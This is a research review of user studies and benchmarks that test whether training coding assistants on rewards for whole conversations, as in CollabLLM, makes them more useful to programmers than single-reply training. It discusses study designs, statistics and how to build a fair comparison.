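# User studies that test whether multi-turn collaborative training makes coding assistants more useful to programmers

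## What multi-turn collaborative training changes in a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a language model that writes and changes software in conversation with a programmer. It answers each request with code or a question, and the conversation continues until the code works or the programmer gives up. Training usually scores each of the assistant's replies by itself. In multi-turn collaborative training, the assistant talks with a second language model that simulates the user, and its replies earn reward according to how the whole conversation turns out. To test whether this difference matters to programmers, researchers can run a user study in which they give real programmers assistants of both kinds and compare the resulting code, the time spent and the effort required.

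For that comparison, both assistants must start from the same base model, which is the model before the training being tested. The single-turn baseline is the assistant trained with rewards that score each reply by itself. It can still hold long conversations, because "single-turn" describes only how much of the conversation each training reward covered.

Assistants trained in these two ways should differ most in how they handle requests that leave something out. For example, a programmer who asks for a function that exports orders to a spreadsheet may care a lot about the date format but not think to mention it, and the assistant can either guess the format or ask. A hidden requirement like this is something the finished code must do that the programmer knows or can decide but leaves out of the opening request.

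### Why scoring single replies favours guessing

Developers usually turn a text-predicting model into an assistant by first training it to imitate good replies. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a conversation up to some point and ranks several candidate replies, and the training makes replies like the highest-ranked ones more likely.

For the export request, that annotator might compare forty lines of tidy code that use an arbitrary date format with the question "Which date format do you want?" The annotator never sees the code that would have followed the answer, so they have to judge the question alone against a function that looks finished. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why language models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request.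 They present this as speculation, and their experiments don't trace the habit in any commercial model back to its annotators.

They were able to test a remedy. They took factual questions, many of them ambiguous, had a simulated user answer each clarifying question, and let the assistant respond to that answer before labelling which first reply was better. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the training would not encourage needless questions. Across three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on these labels raised F1 by 4 to 5 percent compared with training on ordinary ones. F1 combines the share of wanted answers that a system finds with the share of its answers that are wanted. The result fits the explanation, but the gain is modest and comes from trivia questions with answers a few words long, which are quite different from programming tasks.

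### How CollabLLM computes its reward

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer conversations and to code. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and its method is a good one to learn from because every part is explicit.

They begin from the observation that a string of replies can each score well while the conversation goes badly. So they score a reply by what happens after it. At some turn the assistant produces a candidate reply. The simulated user responds, the assistant responds to that, and the conversation runs a little way into one possible future. The procedure generates several such futures, scores each resulting conversation, and credits the candidate reply with the average. Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward (MR):

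$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\left[R^*(h + m + f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the assistant's reply, $h$ is the conversation before it, including the user's latest message, and $g$ is the user's goal. A possible continuation $f$ is drawn from the distribution $P$. The score of the whole conversation ($h$, then $m$, then $f$) is $R^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over continuations.

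Wu and colleagues cap the number of further turns at a window $w$ because running every conversation to its end would take too much computation. In their main training runs, $w$ is 2, and they sample three continuations per reply. The reward therefore only approximates how the whole conversation turns out, and a question gets no extra reward for a benefit that appears four turns later.

The simulated user in these futures is GPT-4o-mini, instructed to act as a person. This is a role-playing simulator, as opposed to a fine-tuned simulator, which developers train on messages written by real users. Wu and colleagues print the instructions for their document-writing task, which tell the model to make vague or incomplete demands early on, make occasional mistakes, and end the chat once it has achieved its goal. The simulated user sees the goal document and must supply specific details if the assistant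 asks for them, but it must not copy the document into the chat.

The score of a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

$S$ measures task success. The procedure extracts the final solution from the conversation and checks it against the goal's reference $y_g$, which for code means running automated tests. In a user study, these would be hidden tests that neither the programmer nor the assistant sees. The middle term is a penalty for length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For coding, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens, and any length beyond that adds no further penalty. The last term is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which judges how engaging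 and interactive the assistant was.

As an invented example, suppose a guess leads to code that fails in all three futures, each with 1,600 tokens of conversation and an interactivity mark of 0.3. Each future scores 0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so the guess also averages −0.5. Suppose a question leads to working code in two of the three futures, each with 1,400 tokens and a mark of 0.6. Those futures score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1, an average of about 0.57. Training then pushes the model towards asking the question.

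Wu and colleagues trained their model to earn higher MR in two ways, offline and online. Offline, they had GPT-4o play the assistant, sampled several replies at each turn and ranked them by MR. One version of their model learned to imitate the top-ranked replies (supervised fine-tuning, SFT). Another learned from pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The coding data contained 500 conversations and 2,627 turns. Online, the model being trained held the simulated conversations itself, so the rewards were based on its own behaviour as it changed. For online training, they used DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

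### One request and four ways to score it

An example from the coding task shows the benefit of considering later turns in the conversation. The user wants a Python function called `task_func` that takes a file path and tokenizes a text file with NLTK, a language-processing library. Tokenizing splits text into pieces such as words. The request doesn't specify which tokenizer to use or whether to clean the text first.

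The base model wrote the function straight away. Its code turned everything to lower case, stripped the punctuation and removed stopwords (very common words like "the" and "of"), though nobody had asked for any of this. The simulated user later objected, but the final code still got the stopwords wrong. The CollabLLM version first asked which tokenizer to use, what to do about errors and whether the package was installed. Its final code passed all the tests.

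Wu and colleagues then scored the two opening replies under different rewards. A language model judging the helpfulness of the reply alone scored the guess higher, since it looks more complete. A reward for task success alone, applied to the reply as it stood, gave both zero because the guess was incorrect code and the question contained no code. When they added the length penalty and the interactivity mark, still without looking ahead, the question scored slightly higher. Under MR, the question scored much higher, most clearly with windows of two or three turns.

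Wu and colleagues picked this single case to illustrate their method. The question was already ahead on brevity and interactivity before later turns were considered. The published instructions for the interactivity judge reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The reward can therefore favour asking both because it leads to better code later and because the judge's instructions reward questions, but only the better code is obviously useful to a programmer.

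### What the simulated coding tests found

For evaluation, Wu and colleagues built BigCodeBench-Chat from 600 problems sampled from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. They gave the simulated user the full problem as its goal. They compared their trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask clarifying questions.

| Version | Pass rate (%) | Tokens the assistant wrote per conversation | Judged interactivity (0–100) |
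|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.3 | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| Base model, prompted to ask | 11.0 | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| SFT (offline) | 11.7 | 1,350 | 42.0 |
| DPO (offline) | 12.3 | 1,350 | 46.7 |
| DPO (online) | 13.0 | 1,310 | 52.0 |
| PPO (online) | 14.0 | 1,350 | 40.7 |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is easy to overestimate. Wu and colleagues report the step from 11.0 to 13.0 percent as an 18.2 percent improvement, which is correct as a ratio but amounts to two more working programs per hundred. They give no margins of error for these rates. Even if all 600 problems had gone into the test, one standard error on a pass rate of 12 percent would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the ordering among the trained versions means little. The most interactive version also did not produce the most working code.

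A bigger reservation about the table is that neither of the two comparison assistants had any further training. The trained versions had learned from conversations in which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, played the assistant, and that alone could have improved their code. Isolating the effect of looking ahead requires a model with the same amount of training on rewards that count only the current reply. Wu and colleagues ran that comparison on document writing, where the forward-looking rewards worked better, but there is no such result for code, even in simulation.

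The version trained on code with online DPO was also tested on questions about short stories, some ambiguous and some clear, to see whether it would still ask for clarification. It asked about 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the base model. It also asked needlessly about 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent, an increase a programmer would notice.

All of these results come from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that failed more than four out of five problems under every recipe. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether the lesson holds for stronger models, using a base model with 36 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote bug reports from real Python projects to make them vague, and the model had to name the functions that needed editing. Without a chance to ask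 questions, it scored an F1 of 44.1 on vague reports and 64.5 on precise ones. Letting it ask questions helped only after it had been trained with simulated users. Some of the skill transferred to fixing the bugs. The success rate on 100 vague reports rose from 0.29 to about 0.36, although on the original precise reports it slipped from 0.558 to about 0.53.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version on task success alone. It located functions as well as the full method did (56.8 against 56.3), but it got worse at adapting to users' preferences and was no better than the untrained model at keeping its questions easy to answer. So rewarding an assistant at the end of the session isn't enough to make it pleasant to work with, and the reward also has to include the user's effort. These users were also all simulated, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation.

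### Whether current models still have the problem

2026 evidence suggests that models with strong scores on single questions still often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer without asking which one was meant. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a September 2026 paper on training models to ask, describes a request for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

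*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Scale AI released in June, provides the most direct measurement for programming. It takes 75 demanding tasks from three existing benchmarks and runs each in two forms. In the single-turn form, the assistant gets the complete specification at the start and works alone. In the multi-turn form, a simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the assistant's work and brings up further requirements one at a time. The same checks grade the final code in both forms.

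Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 percent of the tasks in the first form and 26.7 percent in the second. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0 to 24.7 percent. The 95 percent interval around the second Opus figure is 20 to 34 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Weaker models lost less because they started with lower scores. Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell only from 21.3 to 18.8 percent.

Failing to ask questions doesn't explain the whole drop. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful sessions. Technical bugs made up roughly a third of the labels, and requirements that the user had stated earlier but the assistant never implemented made up roughly another third. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions, which a good question might prevent, made up about 14 percent. In another 12 percent, the simulated user never mentioned the requirement, which the researchers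 count as a likely fault in the benchmark. They also tried a more forthcoming simulated user that provides requirements when the assistant asks. Both top models then solved 29.3 percent, still far below their single-turn scores.

Multi-turn collaborative training could in principle help with more than asking questions, because a reward for the final code penalises forgetting. But these sessions averaged about seven user messages, and a reward that covers only the next two turns, as CollabLLM's does, will miss a requirement that gets lost between the second message and the seventh.

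An assistant might seem more collaborative only because it codes better, which is one reason to hold the base model fixed. *SWE-Together* (2026), another benchmark, built from real coding sessions, reports that stronger assistants need fewer corrections from the simulated user.

CollabLLM and *SWE-INTERACT* also simulate different users. CollabLLM instructed its user to supply details on request. The user in *SWE-INTERACT* is a busy senior developer who dislikes long clarification interviews, answers only one of several questions asked together, and leaves many decisions to the assistant with "your call". An assistant that learned to ask questions with CollabLLM's user might get little information from this one. The model playing the user also affects results, even when the persona is the same. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7 percent of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7 percent when GPT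 5.5 did. That eight-point difference is larger than the gain from training in CollabLLM's coding table.

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with people, but only on writing documents. A user study of coding assistants would test whether the gain appears when real programmers have code to finish and limited patience for questions.

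## Studies with people so far, and the comparison they leave open

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to write documents with an AI assistant. Each person worked with one of three assistants and did not know which. The assistants were the base model, Llama-3.1-8B; the same model with instructions to be proactive; and CollabLLM, the version with multi-turn collaborative training.

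Workers received a document type at random (blog post, creative writing or personal statement) and picked a topic from a list. Before the conversation, they answered at least six questions about what they wanted to write. Someone planning a cyberpunk mystery might say who the detective was and which crime needed solving. The assistant could not see these answers, and workers had instructions to share them gradually instead of pasting them in at once. So workers always knew things the assistant did not, as a programmer does when a request leaves out some requirements.

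Workers then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. After every third exchange they rated the recent conversation from 1 to 10, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction. They earned $10 for a conversation that lasted 28.4 minutes on average, including breaks.

### How much better people rated the trained assistant

Documents written with CollabLLM got an average quality rating of 8.50. Similar shares of workers rated their document at least good with CollabLLM (91.4 percent) and with the base model (88.5 percent), but more gave it a 9 or 10 with CollabLLM (56.9 percent, compared with 39.3 percent). More workers also found CollabLLM highly engaging (63.8 percent, compared with 42.6 percent).

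Wu and colleagues summarise the outcome as a 17.6 percent increase in user satisfaction. That is the gap between 56.9 and 39.3, so it is probably a difference in percentage points between the shares of top marks for the document, not a 17.6 percent rise in the average rating.

The text of the CollabLLM paper has no margins of error and no count of people per arm, but the percentages allow a good guess at the group sizes. Among sizes below 100, only 58 fits all three figures for CollabLLM, and only 61 fits all three for the base model. The rest of the 201 people presumably used the third assistant or gave no final rating. With groups of that size, the 95 percent interval around the 17.6-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 35 points, and the interval for engagement runs from about 4 to 39. People probably did like the trained assistant better, but the true preference could be slight or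 very strong.

The ratings taken during the conversation bear more directly on multi-turn training. Between the sixth and ninth exchanges, ratings of the base model fell, while ratings of the other two assistants rose. CollabLLM was rated higher than the prompted model each time. This roughly fits the idea that an assistant that asks questions early is more useful later, although the prompted model's ratings rose without multi-turn training.

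The written comments fit this picture, with one exception. A user of the base model complained that it agreed with pretty much everything and that there was no discussion. A user of the prompted model said it "asked me the same questions over and over". But a CollabLLM user also complained that it asked for information they had already given, which would frustrate a programmer who had already specified a date format, for example. Wu and colleagues collected 180 comments on weaknesses but print only a handful of representative ones and don't count how often each complaint came up, so it's unclear whether the training made repeated questions rarer.

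### Instructions that could have favoured the trained assistant

As in the simulated coding tests, none of the assistants compared was trained on single-turn rewards, so the ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the assistant for later turns.

It is also unclear whether the arms had the same instructions. The appendix contains two sets. One is labelled as the prompt for the proactive base model. The other, labelled only "System Prompt", describes a proactive, highly interactive assistant that always asks for clarification when a message is unclear. Wu and colleagues don't state which arms received this one. If CollabLLM did and the base model did not, the 17.6-point difference mixes the effect of training with the effect of being told to ask questions. The comparison with the prompted model would be less affected, since both assistants would have had similar instructions.

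The workers also had instructions to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. The rating scale described an assistant worth 7 or 8 points as one that gives useful responses or follow-up questions that move the document forward. The instructions and scale were the same in every arm, but they favor whichever assistant asks more questions. Real users can ignore a question, and some would rate an assistant lower for asking it.

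### Why the time saving is hard to interpret

Workers spent 10.4 percent less time with CollabLLM than with the base model and 15.6 percent less than with the prompted model. Given the average length of a conversation, they saved roughly three to five minutes. Wu and colleagues say the prompted model was slow because it asked unnecessary questions.

However, everyone had to complete eight exchanges. A worker whose document was finished after four still had to continue for four more, so an assistant got little credit for finishing early. The time figure mostly reflects how long people took to complete the eight exchanges, and an assistant with shorter replies could have a better time because there was less to read. Some of the recorded time may also have been spent waiting for replies. According to the task page, replies now arrived ten times faster than before, but heavy traffic could still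 slow them down.

For programmers, the useful measurement is the time until the code works, which a study can measure only if they are free to stop at that point. Wu and colleagues' figure doesn't rule out a saving in that time, but it isn't evidence of one.

The person who wrote each document also rated it, and the study has no independent measure of quality comparable to running hidden tests on code. Self-rating is reasonable for a personal statement, where the writer's opinion counts for a lot. It is less suitable for code, because a programmer can be quite happy with a function that fails on an empty file.

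### A more realistic simulated user

CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing user simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulator affects how much people like the resulting assistant. They trained every assistant from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same algorithm and reward, and varied only the simulated user.

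One assistant was trained with a role-playing simulator that followed Wu and colleagues' instructions. Another was trained with a simulator fine-tuned to write user messages on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Both simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned one also had the advantage of starting each training conversation with a real person's opening message, while the role-playing one generated its own.

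After each simulated conversation of at most five exchanges, two language models rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. Unlike CollabLLM's reward, it had no separate length penalty or interactivity score, and it used no automated tests.

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people for their user study through Prolific, which finds participants for online research. They used the document types and preparatory questions from Wu and colleagues, but had each person talk to two assistants at once. After each message, the participant saw two replies side by side in random positions, chose one, and explained the choice in at least 12 words. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, for at least five turns in total. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair.

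| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

A tie counts as half a win, so 50 percent means no preference. People showed no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, although that training had greatly raised its scores with the same simulator. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped by a margin that a user would notice over several replies but perhaps not in any single one.

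It is tempting to see the 50.6 percent as a failed replication of CollabLLM. I'd resist that reading,

 because the two studies used different rewards and base models, and their participants did different things. The result is still a warning for anyone planning a study of coding assistants. If the trained assistant has only ever practised with a role-playing simulator and programmers see no benefit, the fault may lie with the simulator and not with the idea of rewarding whole conversations.

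Suh and colleagues' intervals also cover only the variation between participants. The researchers trained each kind of assistant once from this base model, and an assistant retrained the same way might have won somewhat more or less often.

In their explanations, participants described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better at using context, though sometimes too long or too literary. The one trained with the role-playing simulator produced thorough drafts that many found stiff and full of bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise but sometimes lost track of earlier details. Keeping track of details would help a programmer, but much of the rest concerns prose style.

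### Choosing between replies, one turn at a time

The side-by-side design is efficient because every participant makes at least five direct comparisons. But it brings back the problem that multi-turn training is supposed to solve. Like an annotator who ranks single replies, a participant may have to choose between a question and a complete draft before seeing what answering the question would lead to.

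The conversation then continues from the winning reply, so each assistant builds on text that its rival may have written. No participant worked with one assistant from start to finish or produced a final document with only one assistant's help. The 58.1 percent therefore measures preference for individual replies within shared conversations. It tended to rise in later turns, which suggests that the assistant made better use of the earlier conversation, but the intervals for single turns are wide.

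Participants spent more time choosing between the replies (a median of 128 seconds) than writing a message (78 seconds). With code, they would have to review two different programs at every turn. Wu and colleagues' design, in which each person uses one assistant throughout, is a better model for a programming study, even though it needs more participants for the same precision.

### Coding results without a coding conversation

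Suh and colleagues chose writing partly because almost anyone can do it, unlike programming in Python. Their evidence about code comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks taken from real WildChat conversations. For each task, the assistant gets the conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Language models check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for the task.

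Across all tasks, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the role-playing simulator 63.9 percent of the time. It satisfied 61.5 percent of the requirements, compared with 53.6 percent for the other. Its advantage was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. The two assistants did not differ significantly in coding and debugging or in mathematics. Suh and colleagues also analyzed requirements about code correctness separately, and on these even the better of the two trained assistants did not differ significantly from the untrained model.

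They suggest that coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends mostly on how well the model solves problems and little on how it interacts with the user. That is plausible for a precise request but less convincing for a vague one, where the correct answer depends on something only the user knows.

WildBench can't show whether multi-turn training helps programmers, because the conversation ends with the assistant's reply. An assistant that asks which date format to use never receives the answer it needs to write a better function. Suh and colleagues note this limitation when discussing another assistant, which they trained on single-turn rewards but did not test with people. The coding result does suggest that multi-turn training with either simulator is unlikely to make a 3-billion-parameter model better at programming itself, so any benefit to programmers would have to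 come through the conversation.

### Programmers who judged conversations without taking part

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) directly studied clarifying questions about code. In its assistant, a small classifier decides whether a request is clear enough to answer. If it isn't, a version of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a 1-billion-parameter model from Google, asks questions first. An ordinary copy of Gemma then writes the answer.

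The example is a JavaScript function called `fetchUserData` that contains only a note to fetch the data from an API (a connection to another program). The ordinary model explained in English what the function was for. The new system asked what data the function should return and what should happen if the connection failed. It wrote the code once it had an answer to the first question.

The model that asks the questions learned by imitation from 9,969 vague requests paired with suitable questions, all generated by GPT-4o-mini. No reward depended on whether a question led to better code, so this isn't multi-turn collaborative training.

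Darji and Lutellier evaluated the system with undergraduate research assistants who had two to four years of coding experience. In the first part, the students compared questions from the fine-tuned model with questions from the ordinary one for 100 vague requests, using a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 a strong preference for the fine-tuned model. The average rating was 3.9 for how precisely the questions addressed the missing detail and 3.56 for how well they fitted the programming task. On fit, the students preferred the fine-tuned model in 45 percent of comparisons and rated it at least equal in 87 percent.

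The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper contains two contradictory accounts of it. Darji and Lutellier measure it with Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the ratings. They first report a medium effect for precision (d = 0.61) and small effects for the other ratings, but then summarise all of them as large (d above 0.8).

In the second part, ten students read 50 pairs of finished conversations, and their preference for the new system was much stronger than in the first part. They favoured its answer for precision in 82 percent of cases and for correctness in 66 percent, and never rated it as less correct.

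But the comparison was unfair because the ordinary model received only the vague request, while the new system also received a reply to its questions. Extra information would help almost any model, even one that asked mediocre questions. A fairer baseline would have let the ordinary model ask its own questions and receive answers too.

The students didn't write the requests or answer the system's questions. A larger language model supplied the answers, and the students rated correctness on a scale. They also didn't have to wait for the questions, which took the system an average of 133 seconds to produce on the researchers' hardware. That delay is hardly noticeable when reading a finished transcript, but it would be frustrating for someone trying to write code. Because every request in the study was vague, nobody had to answer a needless question. Darji and Lutellier consider such questions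 a minor drawback, but their study didn't measure their effect.

### Clarifying a request with tests

Programmers took a more active part in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, a 2024 study by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues. The researchers developed TiCoder, a workflow that clarifies a programmer's request with concrete examples. A language model generates several candidate programs and several tests, and the system runs every test on every candidate. It then shows the programmer one test, and the programmer says whether it matches what they want.

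A programmer might ask for a function that recognises lower-case words joined with an underscore, without specifying whether `aa_bb_cc` counts. TiCoder checks that case with the programmer and, if the answer is no, discards the candidate functions that accept it. In a second version of the workflow, the programmer can also supply the right output when a test is wrong.

To choose which test to show, the system scores each test $t$ by how evenly it divides the candidates:

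$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

Here $G_t^+$ is the set of candidates that pass the test, and $G_t^-$ is the set of those that fail it. With ten candidates, a test that five pass scores 1, while a test that nine pass scores 1/9. The even split is more useful because either answer eliminates half the candidates.

Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers evaluate generated code using the two versions of TiCoder and a baseline that represented the usual way of working with an assistant. With TiCoder, the programmers were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether the code was right and reported significantly less mental effort. This is the only study described here that measured whether participants got something right, rather than what they preferred.

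The researchers also ran TiCoder on two sets of Python problems with a simulated programmer that answered from the reference solution. Within five interactions, the share of problems with a correct top suggestion rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four language models. Real programmers would probably gain less, since they don't have the solution and may not be able to tell whether a complicated test is right.

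TiCoder's user study compared ways of working with existing models and did not test further training. The results support the assumption behind multi-turn collaborative training that a well-chosen question is worth a programmer's time. They also suggest that changing the interface alone may provide much of the benefit.

### The missing comparison

To tell whether multi-turn collaborative training makes a coding assistant more useful, a study would need to have programmers write code with two assistants from the same base model, one trained on rewards for whole conversations and the other on rewards for single replies, and then test the finished code. None of these four studies did this, though other studies may have. Suh and colleagues had both kinds of assistant, but people used only the kind trained on rewards for whole conversations, and they used it to write documents. Fakhoury and colleagues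 studied programmers and used an objective measure, but did not compare training methods.

| Study | Participants | Task | Arms | Same base model | Arm trained on single-turn rewards | Objective outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 201 Mechanical Turk workers | Writing a document with one assistant | Base model; base model prompted to be proactive; CollabLLM | Yes | No | Time, with at least eight exchanges required |
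| Suh and colleagues | 283 Prolific participants | Writing a document and choosing between two replies at each turn | Untrained; trained with role-playing simulator; trained with fine-tuned simulator | Yes | Not in the user study | None |
| Darji and Lutellier | Undergraduate research assistants, ten in the second part | Rating pairs of clarifying questions and finished coding conversations | Assistant with fine-tuned question-asker; ordinary model | Yes | No, the question-asker learned by imitation | None |
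| Fakhoury and colleagues | 15 programmers | Evaluating generated code | Two versions of TiCoder; usual workflow | No training compared | No | Whether programmers judged the code correctly |

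## Building two assistants that differ only in training

The missing comparison requires a second assistant trained and selected in the same way as the first, but without the reward for later turns. Otherwise, programmers might do better with the multi-turn assistant only because it was trained longer on programming tasks, or because its developers picked a better checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

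Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator in their comparison, and a coding study needs equally strict control. The two assistants must have the same base model, judges, scoring rubric, sampling settings, algorithm, training tasks, amount of training and rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

### What the two assistants must share

Both training recipes should start from the same checkpoint and train the same set of weights. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, whereas Suh and colleagues updated every weight. A study can use either method, provided it uses the same one for both assistants.

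Both assistants should train on the same tasks, with the same details missing from each request. If only one assistant practised on vague requests, it would probably handle them better whatever its reward. Any example replies should also come from the same source. CollabLLM's offline version learns from GPT-4o's replies, so a single-turn baseline for it would have to learn from them too.

The judge and its rubric affect how often an assistant asks questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trained a model to ask questions about maths problems and varied the reward. The model asked most when it was rewarded only for helpfulness, and the paper concluded that it also needed a reward for efficiency. Two assistants trained with different rubrics could therefore differ in how often they ask questions, even if both rewards covered the same number of turns.

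The amount of training is the hardest thing to equalise. One of Suh and colleagues' multi-turn runs took about 300 steps of 320 simulated conversations each, with up to five assistant replies per conversation. A single-turn assistant trained with the same number of rewards might learn from only a fifth as many replies. Matching the number of replies seems fairer, although the single-turn assistant then receives more rewards. Researchers could also train each assistant until its reward stops rising and report how long that took.

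*3DCodeFactory* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 27-billion-parameter model on 5,045 tasks that involve writing code for 3D scenes. Both versions had the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and made one pass through their data. The first learned from complete records of an assistant running, inspecting and editing its code, while the second saw only each task and the final code. The model scored 53.02 on the 3D benchmark before training, and the first version scored 70.13 and the second 58.38. Seeing the corrections may well have helped, but the complete records also contain more text per task, so the first version received more training. The extra turns were also between the model and its tools, with no user involved.

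Researchers should decide how they will choose checkpoints before training begins. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant every 20 steps on conversations held out from training and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward at the point where the reward levelled off. In a comparison of training methods, each assistant's checkpoint should be chosen by that assistant's own reward. Choosing both by their success in whole conversations would give the single-turn assistant some of the multi-turn optimization being tested, even though it seems fairer. Researchers would also spoil the comparison if they piloted several checkpoints of the assistant they favour on colleagues and kept the most pleasant one.

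### Two meanings of "single-turn baseline"

Suppose a log contains a real conversation in which a programmer asks for a spreadsheet export, gets code, complains about the dates and gets a corrected version. For their single-turn training, Suh and colleagues would cut this conversation into two problems. In one, the model gets only the request and writes a reply. In the other, it gets the request, the original code and the complaint, and writes the next reply. Each problem ends with the model's reply, which the judges score.

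Their multi-turn training takes only the opening request from the log. A simulated user continues the conversation from there, and the whole conversation gets one score at the end. The algorithm, GRPO, generates five conversations from each opening request and makes the assistant's replies in the better-scoring ones more likely.

The two assistants differ in how much of the conversation the reward covers and in where their training conversations come from. The single-turn assistant trains on messages from real people, but the earlier replies in those conversations came from another model, such as GPT-3.5. The multi-turn assistant has to deal with the consequences of its own replies, but its user is artificial. Practice with its own mistakes could be the reason if it turns out better, and the artificial user could be the reason if it turns out worse.

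This comparison still helps a developer who has many logs and wants to know whether to train on them directly or build a simulator, but it can't isolate the effect of rewarding later turns.

Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of counting later turns in the reward. They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. They kept the simulated conversations and varied how many turns after a reply counted towards its reward. With zero further turns, the reward formula covers the conversation only up to the reply being scored. Any difference between the resulting assistants should then come from counting later turns.

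Even here, the conversations can diverge. Wu and colleagues build training data by continuing each conversation from the highest-ranked reply, so a reward that scores guesses higher produces conversations full of guesses. Because the reward causes this difference, it can reasonably count as part of the reward's effect. Researchers who want to exclude it can give both recipes the same set of unfinished conversations.

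Those unfinished conversations could be real. Suh and colleagues suggest cutting real conversations at any turn and simulating only a few turns from there, because a simulated user becomes less believable the longer it runs. In a coding study, both assistants could start from the same real fragments. The single-turn reward would cover only the next reply, and the multi-turn reward would include a few more turns. As with CollabLLM's short window, the multi-turn reward would miss any benefits that appear later.

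The baseline with matched conversations is the better choice for testing whether multi-turn collaborative training helps programmers. A baseline trained directly on logs could be a useful extra arm if there is enough money.

### How far single-turn training gets by itself

Suh and colleagues also tested their single-turn assistant on WildBench, where it won 67.9 percent of comparisons with the untrained model. It also beat all three assistants trained with role-playing simulators, winning 63.0 percent of comparisons against the one whose simulator invented every user message, 57.3 percent against the one whose simulated conversations began with real opening messages, and 57.9 percent against the one whose simulator also took on varied personas, such as an impatient user. Against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, it won 49.3 percent, which is a tie given the 2.8-point margin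 of error.

Suh and colleagues argue that WildBench favours the single-turn assistant because the benchmark and that assistant's training both use single replies to real conversations. They therefore see the tie as a good result for multi-turn training with a realistic simulator.

The assistants also held whole conversations with five kinds of simulated user. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The role-playing column shows the strongest assistant of that type, whose simulator had real openings and varied personas.

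| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Single-turn training | Multi-turn, role-playing simulator | Multi-turn, fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 63.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, real opening and varied personas | 63.1 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on separate, newer conversations | 61.1 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

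The multi-turn assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator leads in every row, scoring 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-turn assistant. But single-turn training alone achieved 91 to 96 percent of the multi-turn assistant's gain over the untrained model. In the last row, for example, the multi-turn assistant gained 21.7 points and the single-turn assistant gained 19.8. Without a single-turn arm, all 21.7 points would appear to come from multi-turn training.

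This test probably favours the multi-turn assistants, because it scores whole conversations, which is what they were trained for. The conversations were also general, and later turns might matter more in programming tasks with hidden requirements, where a single answer can decide whether the code passes. Still, anyone planning a user study should expect two trained assistants to differ much less than a trained and an untrained one.

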